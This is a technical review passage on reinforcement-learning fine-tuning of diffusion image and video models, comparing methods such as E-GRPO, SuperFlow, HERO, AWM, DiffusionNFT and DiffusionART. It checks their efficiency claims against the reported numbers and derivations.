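The number of updates can be a misleading measure of how many samples training needs, as the same paper shows. Wang and colleagues stress that their model needed 5,000 updates, whereas an earlier system trained with DPO needed 20,000. But each of their iterations generated and scored 720 clips (ten for each of 72 noisy recordings) and made only four updates, so 5,000 updates took 1,250 iterations and 900,000 reward queries. This was feasible because neural networks computed the score, but it would not be feasible with human listeners.

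### Merging low-entropy steps

*E-GRPO*, a paper of 2026, starts from the observation that some denoising steps add too little noise to produce distinguishable results. It measures this by entropy, which for a Gaussian step with standard deviation s is

½ · log(2πe · s²)

per coordinate. With Flow-GRPO's schedule and steps of 0.1, s is 0.66 at t = 0.9 but only 0.07 at t = 0.1, so the entropy falls from about 1.0 to −1.2 (the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative). Images that branch at the later step look almost the same, and the reward function has little to distinguish them by.

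E-GRPO merges several consecutive low-entropy steps into one larger SDE step and uses the ODE sampler for the rest. The added variance is proportional to the step's length, so merging k equal steps raises the entropy by about ½ · log k per coordinate. The method computes advantages only among samples that share the same merged step, so the reward can be attributed to a single random decision. A merged step also needs one network evaluation and one gradient instead of k of each.

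Merging is limited, however, because large SDE steps leave too much noise behind. With Flow-GRPO's formula and an accurate noise estimate, a step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 leaves about 4% more noise than the network was trained on at t = 0.4. A merged step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.3 leaves 24% too much. Flow-CPS would avoid this problem.

### Group sizes set by reward variance

Wang and colleagues discard groups in which every clip earns the same reward, since GRPO cannot learn from them, but they first have to generate and score all ten clips. SuperFlow is designed to avoid this waste. According to Liu, He and Li, it tracks how much the rewards vary for each prompt and generates more images for prompts with high variance and fewer for the others.

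Generating more images for prompts whose rewards vary more can reduce the variance of the estimated mean rewards without adding reward queries. Suppose that the rewards for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3, those for another have a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are 48 images in total. With 24 images for each prompt, the variances of the two group means add up to 0.0042. With 36 for the first prompt and 12 for the second, they add up to 0.0033, which is 20% less.

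Low variance does not always mean that a prompt is easy, although the survey describes it that way. If each image passes with probability p and otherwise fails, the variance is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when a prompt almost always fails or almost always succeeds. When p = 0.01, a group of 24 images has only a 21% chance of containing a success. A rule based on variance would make that group even smaller, although the model needs more samples to learn anything from such a prompt.

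The survey reports that SuperFlow outperformed Flow-GRPO by 1.7% to 16.0% while using 5.4% to 56.3% of the original training steps. The survey's summary table labels the second range "training cost", but the number of steps doesn't measure that, because an update with more images takes longer. SuperFlow also changes how each denoising step's advantage is calculated, so the group sizes don't account for the whole reduction in steps.

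### When people do the scoring

InstructGPT's developers collected human rankings, trained a reward model on them, and used that model instead of people to score the 256,000 answers generated during reinforcement learning. ImageReward and PickScore play the same role for images. But this approach needs a large dataset, and PickScore's had 584,000 preference pairs. A general reward model may also be useless for an unusual request.

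The alternative is to have a person judge images during training. At five seconds per image, judging the 50,000 images of a DDPO run would take 69 hours. D3PO, which applies DPO to human judgements collected during training, reduced the number of labels to about 5,000 per task. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reduced it to 512 for four tasks, which would take about 43 minutes at the same speed.

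HERO trains Stable Diffusion v1.5 on one prompt at a time. Each round has five stages:

1. The model generates 64 images. A person marks each one as good or bad and picks the best.
2. A small network learns to map the compressed images to vectors, so that good images lie closer to the best one than bad images do.
3. The reward for each image is the cosine similarity between its vector and that of the best image.
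4. DDPO updates the diffusion model with these rewards.
5. The next round starts from noise close to the x_T of images that the person liked. By default, half the new images start near the noise of the best image and half near that of a randomly chosen good one.

(The published loss for the second stage has the wrong sign for a similarity score. Minimising it as printed would push the good images away from the best one.)

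The second and third stages extract more information from each label, because the similarity score also ranks images within the good and bad classes, while a good-or-bad label gives every good image the same reward. On a task with narcissus flowers reflected in water, HERO succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 78% when it used the labels directly as rewards and 82% when it measured similarity to the average good image instead of the best one.

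Hiranaka and colleagues compared HERO with several alternatives on four prompts, using 512 labels for each:

| Task | Pretrained | DreamBooth | DDPO with PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35% | 48% | 71% | 81% |
| Black cat inside a cardboard box | 42% | 45% | 56% | 75% |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 41% | 85% | 62% | 91% |
| Mountains seen from a train window | 41% | 92% | 38% | 99.5% |

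DreamBooth fine-tunes the model on a few example pictures, here the four best chosen by the evaluator. The PickScore runs lasted 50 rounds instead of eight, yet they made the train window less likely to appear. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people generally prefer a landscape without a window in front of it, so the general reward model worked against the request. On the same task, a prompt rewritten by GPT-4 succeeded 94% of the time without training or labels, so it makes sense to try a better prompt first.

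HERO and D3PO can be compared on the hand task, where the prompt was "1 hand" and an image succeeded if the hand looked normal. HERO raised the success rate from 12% to 34% with 1,152 labels, while D3PO reached 33% with about 5,000. The claim that HERO is four times as efficient comes from this comparison. The factor of four is approximate because Hiranaka and colleagues took D3PO's result from the D3PO paper, where other people had judged the hands.

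Some of the improvement in HERO's success rates may also come from its starting noise rather than the updated network. The finished system starts its images near the stored noises, whereas the pretrained model starts from ordinary random noise. Good starting points would help even without fine-tuning, and running the fine-tuned network from fresh noise would separate the two effects. Hiranaka and colleagues prove that the new starting noises have about the same length as ordinary Gaussian noise, but this does not show that they are equally varied, since a thousand copies of a single noise array would pass the same test. Their measurements show slightly less variety than with the pretrained model.

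Some of what the model learns carries over to other prompts. After Hiranaka and colleagues trained it on one prompt to avoid nudity, the share of safe images on 14 other risky prompts rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. These images also started from the stored noises. Such transfer matters because few people would have the patience to label 512 images for every new prompt.

Hardware time matters again when a person is waiting for the next batch. HERO can limit the update to the last few denoising steps, which are the least noisy. On the hand task, this cut the training time per round from 595 seconds with all 20 steps to 150 seconds with five. These times are almost exactly proportional to the number of trained steps, so they probably exclude sampling and labelling. Hiranaka and colleagues found that five steps worked reasonably well. Wang and colleagues instead trained on early steps, and MixGRPO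 starts with them. Late steps may be adequate for HERO because the stored starting noises already determine much of the layout.

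## Training on rewards without the denoising decision process

Treating each denoising step as an action means that the sampler has to add noise, the program has to store every intermediate state, and the update has to run the network again at each stored step. Starting in September 2025, several research groups kept the outer loop, in which the current model generates images and learns from their scores, but dropped the per-step actions. They store only the finished image and its reward. They then add fresh noise to the image, as in pretraining, and train the network with a denoising loss that depends on the reward. Researchers call these forward-process methods because adding noise is the forward direction of a diffusion model.

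### DDPO as denoising with noisy targets

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) argues that DDPO already trains with a denoising loss, but with a noisier target than pretraining uses. DDPO's per-step log-density falls with the squared distance between the sampled state and the network's predicted mean. In a flow-matching model, that mean is a linear function of the predicted velocity. Making the step more probable therefore fits the velocity to a target that depends on two neighbouring noisy states. Pretraining instead fits it to ε − x_0, which depends on the finished image.

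The proof has three steps. Let s be the noise level just below t, so that the sampler moves from x_t to x_s.

1. If the sampler exactly reverses the noising process, the pair (x_s, x_t) has the same distribution whether it comes from denoising or from adding noise.
2. When noise is added, x_t given x_s is Gaussian, so the score ∇ log p(x_t | x_s) has a simple formula. Maximising DDPO's log-density amounts to fitting the model's score to this quantity, apart from an error that vanishes as the steps shrink.
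3. Averaged over all the x_s that could belong to a given x_t, the target equals ∇ log p(x_t). The target based on the clean image, ∇ log p(x_t | x_0), has the same average, so both regressions have the same solution.

The targets differ in variance. Even when x_0 and x_t are both known, x_s still contains randomness of its own, which adds the following variance in each dimension:

κ = (1 − t)² s² / ( t² · [ t²(1 − s)² − s²(1 − t)² ] )

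If the data are single numbers from N(0, 1), the clean target at t = 0.5 has variance 2. A step of 0.1 adds 3.2 to this variance, and a step of 0.01 adds 48, because the random movement over a short step is much larger than the systematic movement. A sampler with shorter steps has more of them to add up, so the variance of a whole trajectory's gradient does not increase as sharply, but the computation grows.

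These theorems concern regression without rewards, but the argument extends to DDPO's weighted gradient. DDPO estimates the gradient for a finished image from the one trajectory the sampler took. Adding fresh noise to the image gives an estimate that does not depend on that trajectory. The extension also assumes exact reversal, which real training satisfies only roughly. For example, Flow-GRPO's sampler uses half the noise strength of the exact reversal, takes large steps and applies guidance.

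Xue, Ge and colleagues tested the variance claim by pretraining models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64 with each kind of target. The noisy targets gave consistently worse FID for the same amount of training. This confirms the effect in pretraining but does not show how much it contributes to DDPO's slowness in reinforcement learning.

### Advantage Weighted Matching

Their method, AWM, draws 24 images per prompt, computes group advantages and adds noise to each image at several levels. With one update per batch, its gradient is that of

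A · ‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0)‖² + β · ‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − v_ref(x_t, t, c)‖²

apart from weights that depend on t. For a good image, the first term is ordinary denoising training. For a bad one, the sign flips and the velocity moves away from the target, which never happens in reward-weighted regression. A squared error with a negative weight has no minimum, so this term gives the network no place to stop. AWM limits the danger by using each batch only once and by penalising distance from v_ref, a slowly moving average of recent versions of the model.

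The original version of the paper reports that AWM needed 8 times fewer GPU hours than Flow-GRPO to match its GenEval score, 10.5 times fewer for PickScore and 23.6 times fewer for text rendering. The claimed 24-fold speed-up comes from the text rendering result. A later version gives factors of 16.5, 34.7 and 19.1 for the same tasks, and a final GenEval score of 0.985.

Lower variance can explain only part of these savings, because AWM also uses less compute per image. It samples in 14 steps, trains on six noise levels per image and uses no guidance. By the formula in the previous section, an image takes about 14 + 3 · 6 = 32 forward evaluations, compared with 2 · (10 + 3 · 10) = 80 for Flow-GRPO. AWM would therefore use about 2.5 times less compute even if both methods learned the same amount from each image.

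The speed-ups also depend on the target score. In the later version, AWM reached a PickScore of 23.11 in 28 GPU hours, while Flow-GRPO took 956 to reach 23.01. But AWM then needed 992 hours to reach 24.03, and Tong and colleagues got 24.02 from Flow-GRPO by weakening its KL penalty.

### DiffusionNFT

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, do without a likelihood altogether. One round of their method works as follows:

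1. Generate 24 images for each of 48 prompts with any sampler, and score them.
2. Turn each reward into a number r between 0 and 1 by subtracting the group mean, dividing by a scale factor, clipping the result to between −1 and 1, and mapping that range onto 0 to 1. An average image gets 0.5.
3. Add fresh noise to each image, and let u = ε − x_0 be the usual velocity target.
4. Minimise r · ‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − u‖².
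5. Move the model that generates the images part of the way towards the trained one.

In the fourth step, v⁺ = v_old + β(v_θ − v_old) and v⁻ = v_old − β(v_θ − v_old), where v_old is the velocity of the model that generated the images. The two are mirror images around v_old, so fitting v⁻ to a bad image pushes v_θ away from it. Multiplying out the squares shows that the loss fits v_θ to the target

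v_old + ((2r − 1)/β) · (u − v_old)

With β = 1, a perfect image (r = 1) has the ordinary target u, and an average one has v_old. The worst possible image has a target as far from v_old as u is, but on the opposite side. Every image therefore has a definite target, which the negative term in AWM does not provide.

The best solution of the DiffusionNFT loss need not have velocities that describe a single set of images at all noise levels, although the loss uses properly noised images and Zheng and colleagues state that this keeps the model consistent with a noising process. In the earlier example, the finished images were the numbers −1 and 1, equally common, and the predicted clean image for the state 0.1 at t = 0.5 was 0.20. If the reward favours 1 and β = 1, the best solution raises this prediction to 1.16, but near t = 0 it predicts only −1 or 1. No set of images fits both predictions.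 Classifier-free guidance can overshoot in the same way.

DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 rounds of training on GenEval alone, while Flow-GRPO took over 5,000 rounds to reach 0.95. The DiffusionNFT run still scored more than a million images, at 1,152 per round. Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time across four tasks, so the often-quoted factor of 25 is the top of the range.

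A longer recipe with five rewards produced a single model that scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text rendering and 23.80 on PickScore. The Flow-GRPO models, each trained on one reward, did well on their own task but much worse on the others. For example, the one trained on GenEval scored 0.66 on text rendering.

### Why the starting scores differ

Flow-GRPO's GenEval score started at 0.63, not 0.24, although both methods began with the same pretrained weights. The difference is guidance, as the scores of the untrained model show:

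| Measure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Text rendering | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| PickScore | 20.51 | 22.34 |
| ImageReward | −0.58 | 0.85 |

Measured from the guided model, DiffusionNFT gains 0.35 on GenEval and Flow-GRPO gains 0.32. DiffusionNFT's gain of 0.74 is measured from the model with guidance switched off, so more than half of it makes up for the missing guidance, which a user could restore without any training.

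The unguided model's low starting point exaggerates its improvement but not its speed, since it had to improve more to reach the same level. The finished model works without guidance, so it needs half as many network evaluations per image. The same saving applies during training, so up to a factor of 2 in the efficiency comparison comes from dropping guidance, not from the choice of loss.

### Separating the objective, the likelihood and the sampler

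AWM and DiffusionNFT each change several things at once. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of these changes by varying the objective, the likelihood estimator and the sampler. Their trajectory estimator sums the log-densities of the denoising steps, as in DDPO. The alternative uses the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the bound on the log-likelihood that underlies ordinary diffusion training. It adds noise to the finished image and uses the negative of the weighted denoising loss as the image's log-likelihood.

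The objectives were a plain policy gradient, two versions that also limit the distance from the previous model, and GRPO. The results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained on GenEval, were:

| Objective | Likelihood estimator | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Trajectory | SDE | 0.92 | 21.39 | 0.83 |
| Plain | Trajectory | SDE with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 | 1.15 |
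| Plain | ELBO | SDE | 0.90 | 22.00 | 0.75 |
| Plain | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.77 | 1.19 |
| Proximal | ELBO | SDE | 0.96 | 23.25 | 1.35 |
| Proximal | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.85 | 1.26 |
| Advantage regression | ELBO | SDE | 0.94 | 22.79 | 1.16 |
| Advantage regression | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.97 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | ELBO | ODE | 0.94 | 22.45 | 1.03 |

The proximal objective with the ELBO and an ODE sampler reached 0.95 in about 90 GPU hours, compared with 423 for Flow-GRPO. The time varied by about 5% over three runs. Choi and colleagues describe the method as 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT. They conclude that the ELBO estimator matters more than the objective or the sampler.

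This does not appear in the final scores. Only the plain objective has results for both estimators, and with the same unguided SDE sampler, the ELBO version scored slightly lower on GenEval than the trajectory version (0.90 against 0.92). That ELBO configuration was also the only one that needed gradient clipping to stay stable. A complete comparison is impossible because the trajectory estimator cannot work with an ODE sampler.

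The evidence on speed is stronger, but most of the speedup came from changing the sampler. With an SDE sampler, the ELBO method was only 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. Switching to an ODE sampler raised this to 4.68 times, mainly because good images then took 10 steps instead of 40. Flow-GRPO can use crude 10-step SDE images because it only ranks them, but an ELBO method trains on the images themselves and would presumably learn their leftover noise.

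The ELBO estimator improved learning per image. Both ELBO versions reached 0.95 after far fewer prompts than Flow-GRPO. The listed settings are 360 rounds for the ELBO runs and 4,100 for Flow-GRPO, with 48 prompts per round and 24 images per prompt, or about 415,000 reward queries against 4.7 million. The estimator therefore seems to explain the smaller number of images, while the ODE sampler, which only the ELBO estimator allows, seems to explain most of the time saved.

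Choi and colleagues' own ablation casts doubt on their claim that the improvement comes from the quality of the likelihood estimate. Only two of the six estimators did not train stably, and both used (1 − t)/t, the weighting that follows from the actual bound. Equal weights and weights that adapt to the size of the error both worked, although neither gives the true bound. Xue, Ge and colleagues also found that weights of 1 or t worked better than (1 − t)/t, and DiffusionNFT collapsed with a weight of 1 − t. The weight (1 − t)/t is 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9, so a likely explanation is that training suffers when the low-noise levels dominate, as TempFlow-GRPO's noise weights also suggested.

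The objective may matter more than the table implies. With the trajectory estimator, the plain objective took about 750 GPU hours and is listed with a score of 0.93, so it was slower than Flow-GRPO even though both use step likelihoods. Choi and colleagues report a headline improvement from 0.24 to 0.95, but 0.24 is the unguided score, and according to their appendix, they evaluated all methods on GenEval with a guidance weight of 4.5. The matching starting score would be 0.63.

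The study by Choi and colleagues is also a partial replication of earlier work. If DiffusionNFT is half as efficient as the new method, it is about 2.3 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. That supports the claim that DiffusionNFT is more efficient, but the gain is smaller than the 3 to 25 times reported in its own paper. AWM reached only 0.89 on GenEval and 0.80 on text rendering, well short of its published results, though these runs lasted just 200 and 100 rounds respectively and may have stopped too early.

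### Collapse in forward-process training

DiffusionNFT's training can also be unstable, which its efficiency figures don't reflect. Without the loss on bad images, rewards collapse almost at once. Training also collapses, after a fast start, if the images come from the newest model rather than a lagging average of past versions. Wan, Chen and colleagues offered an explanation in *DiffusionART* in October 2026.

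They compare two velocities at a noisy state. One is v_old, which the sampler uses. The other is the average of ε − x_0 over noised copies of the images that this sampler makes. For a perfect model the two are equal, but in practice they differ by some gap e. Let q be the average of r over the finished images that could lie behind x_t. At the start of an update, the DiffusionNFT loss pushes the velocity in the direction

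2g + (2q − 1) · e

where g is the covariance between r and the velocity target at that state. The first term raises the reward. The second has nothing to do with improvement, since it pulls the model towards its own noised outputs at promising states and pushes it away from them at poor ones. The loss on good images alone contains q · e and the loss on bad images alone contains −(1 − q) · e, so using both cancels much of the effect. The cancellation is complete only where q = 0.5. At low noise, x_t already reveals whether the image is good, and q moves towards 0 or 1. The overshoot in the example with −1 and 1 suggests that the DiffusionNFT update can itself create such a gap.

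Wan and colleagues attribute the benefit of the lagging average to the term β² · ‖v_θ − v_old‖² in the loss, which pulls the model back towards the older version. Two of their experiments fit this explanation. When they generated images with the lagging model but removed the pull towards it, training still collapsed. When they dropped the lagging model but made two updates per batch, so that the second update was pulled back towards the model as it was before the first, training did not collapse but became 15 times slower. The amount of lag has to suit the task, and settings tuned for GenEval could make training on FLUX collapse.

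This problem may extend beyond DiffusionNFT, since AWM penalises distance from a moving average and Choi and colleagues used DiffusionNFT's averaging scheme in their runs.

DiffusionART, Wan and colleagues' method, uses the states that the sampler visits but not their likelihoods. For each prompt, it computes the covariance between the rewards and the finished arrays, which gives an average direction from bad images to good ones. It then moves the velocity at every visited state in that direction. Neighbor GRPO uses a similar sum over intermediate states. But a single direction per prompt can miss improvements. For example, if the finished images are the numbers −1, 0 and 1, with rewards of 0, −1 and 0, the covariance is zero, even though a policy gradient would make 0 less likely.

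On the video model HunyuanVideo, DiffusionART took 12.0 times fewer GPU hours to reach DiffusionNFT's late-stage reward, and 11.7 times fewer to reach that of a faster version of Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method. DiffusionART's final reward was 28.8% higher than DiffusionNFT's and 53.0% higher than the faster Flow-GRPO's, so DiffusionNFT's reward was about 19% higher than the faster Flow-GRPO's. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, but they provide no evidence that DiffusionNFT's large speed advantage on images carries over to video.

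### Group preferences, reward gradients and fixed datasets

*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) also keeps online sampling but replaces the policy gradient with a preference loss over groups of images. Its premise is that GRPO works mainly because it compares images within a group. The method, DGPO, uses ODE samplers, and the paper reports that it trains about 20 times faster than Flow-GRPO.

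Another approach trains the model by backpropagating from the reward. ReFL differentiates the reward of a final image predicted in one step from a partly denoised one, while DRaFT differentiates the reward of the finished image and stops the backward pass early to save memory. These methods learn efficiently, but they need a differentiable reward, and Zheng and colleagues note that memory use and exploding gradients restrict them to the low-noise steps.

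Offline preference methods also drop the sampling loop. *Refining Few-Step Text-to-Multiview Diffusion via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Diffusion-DPO as training on pairs of images from a fixed dataset and making the preferred image more likely relative to the reference model. This requires no reward queries during training, but the model never gets feedback on its latest mistakes.

### What per-step actions still offer

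The strongest argument for the decision process is that its step likelihoods are exact for the sampler in use, even when the sampler takes few steps or the model no longer truly reverses the noising process. A denoising loss relies on the model reversing that process. The difference should matter most for samplers with very few steps, the case for which Fan and Lee first proposed reinforcement learning. Exact likelihoods have brought little visible benefit for ordinary image models. Flow-GRPO does not use the exact likelihood ratio of a trajectory, and the forward-process methods match its scores with cruder estimates.

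Black-box rewards are a good reason to prefer policy gradients to reward backpropagation, but not to prefer DDPO to AWM, DiffusionNFT or the ELBO methods, which also need only a score for each finished image.

Step-level feedback is harder to replace. A method that discards the trajectory cannot tell which random draw spoiled an image, and it cannot use a tree of branched samples or the reward gained at a single step. This has not measurably lowered scores on GenEval, where DenseGRPO and TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.97 with per-step credit, while DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 and AWM 0.985 without it. But scores this close to the maximum can hardly separate the methods, and longer or more complex outputs might reveal a difference. Liu, He and Li report that Euphonium, which steers each step of a video sampler with the gradient of a reward model for noisy states, converged 1.66 times faster. Even this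 kind of feedback does not strictly require per-step likelihoods, because a forward-process method can learn from images made by any sampler, including a steered one.
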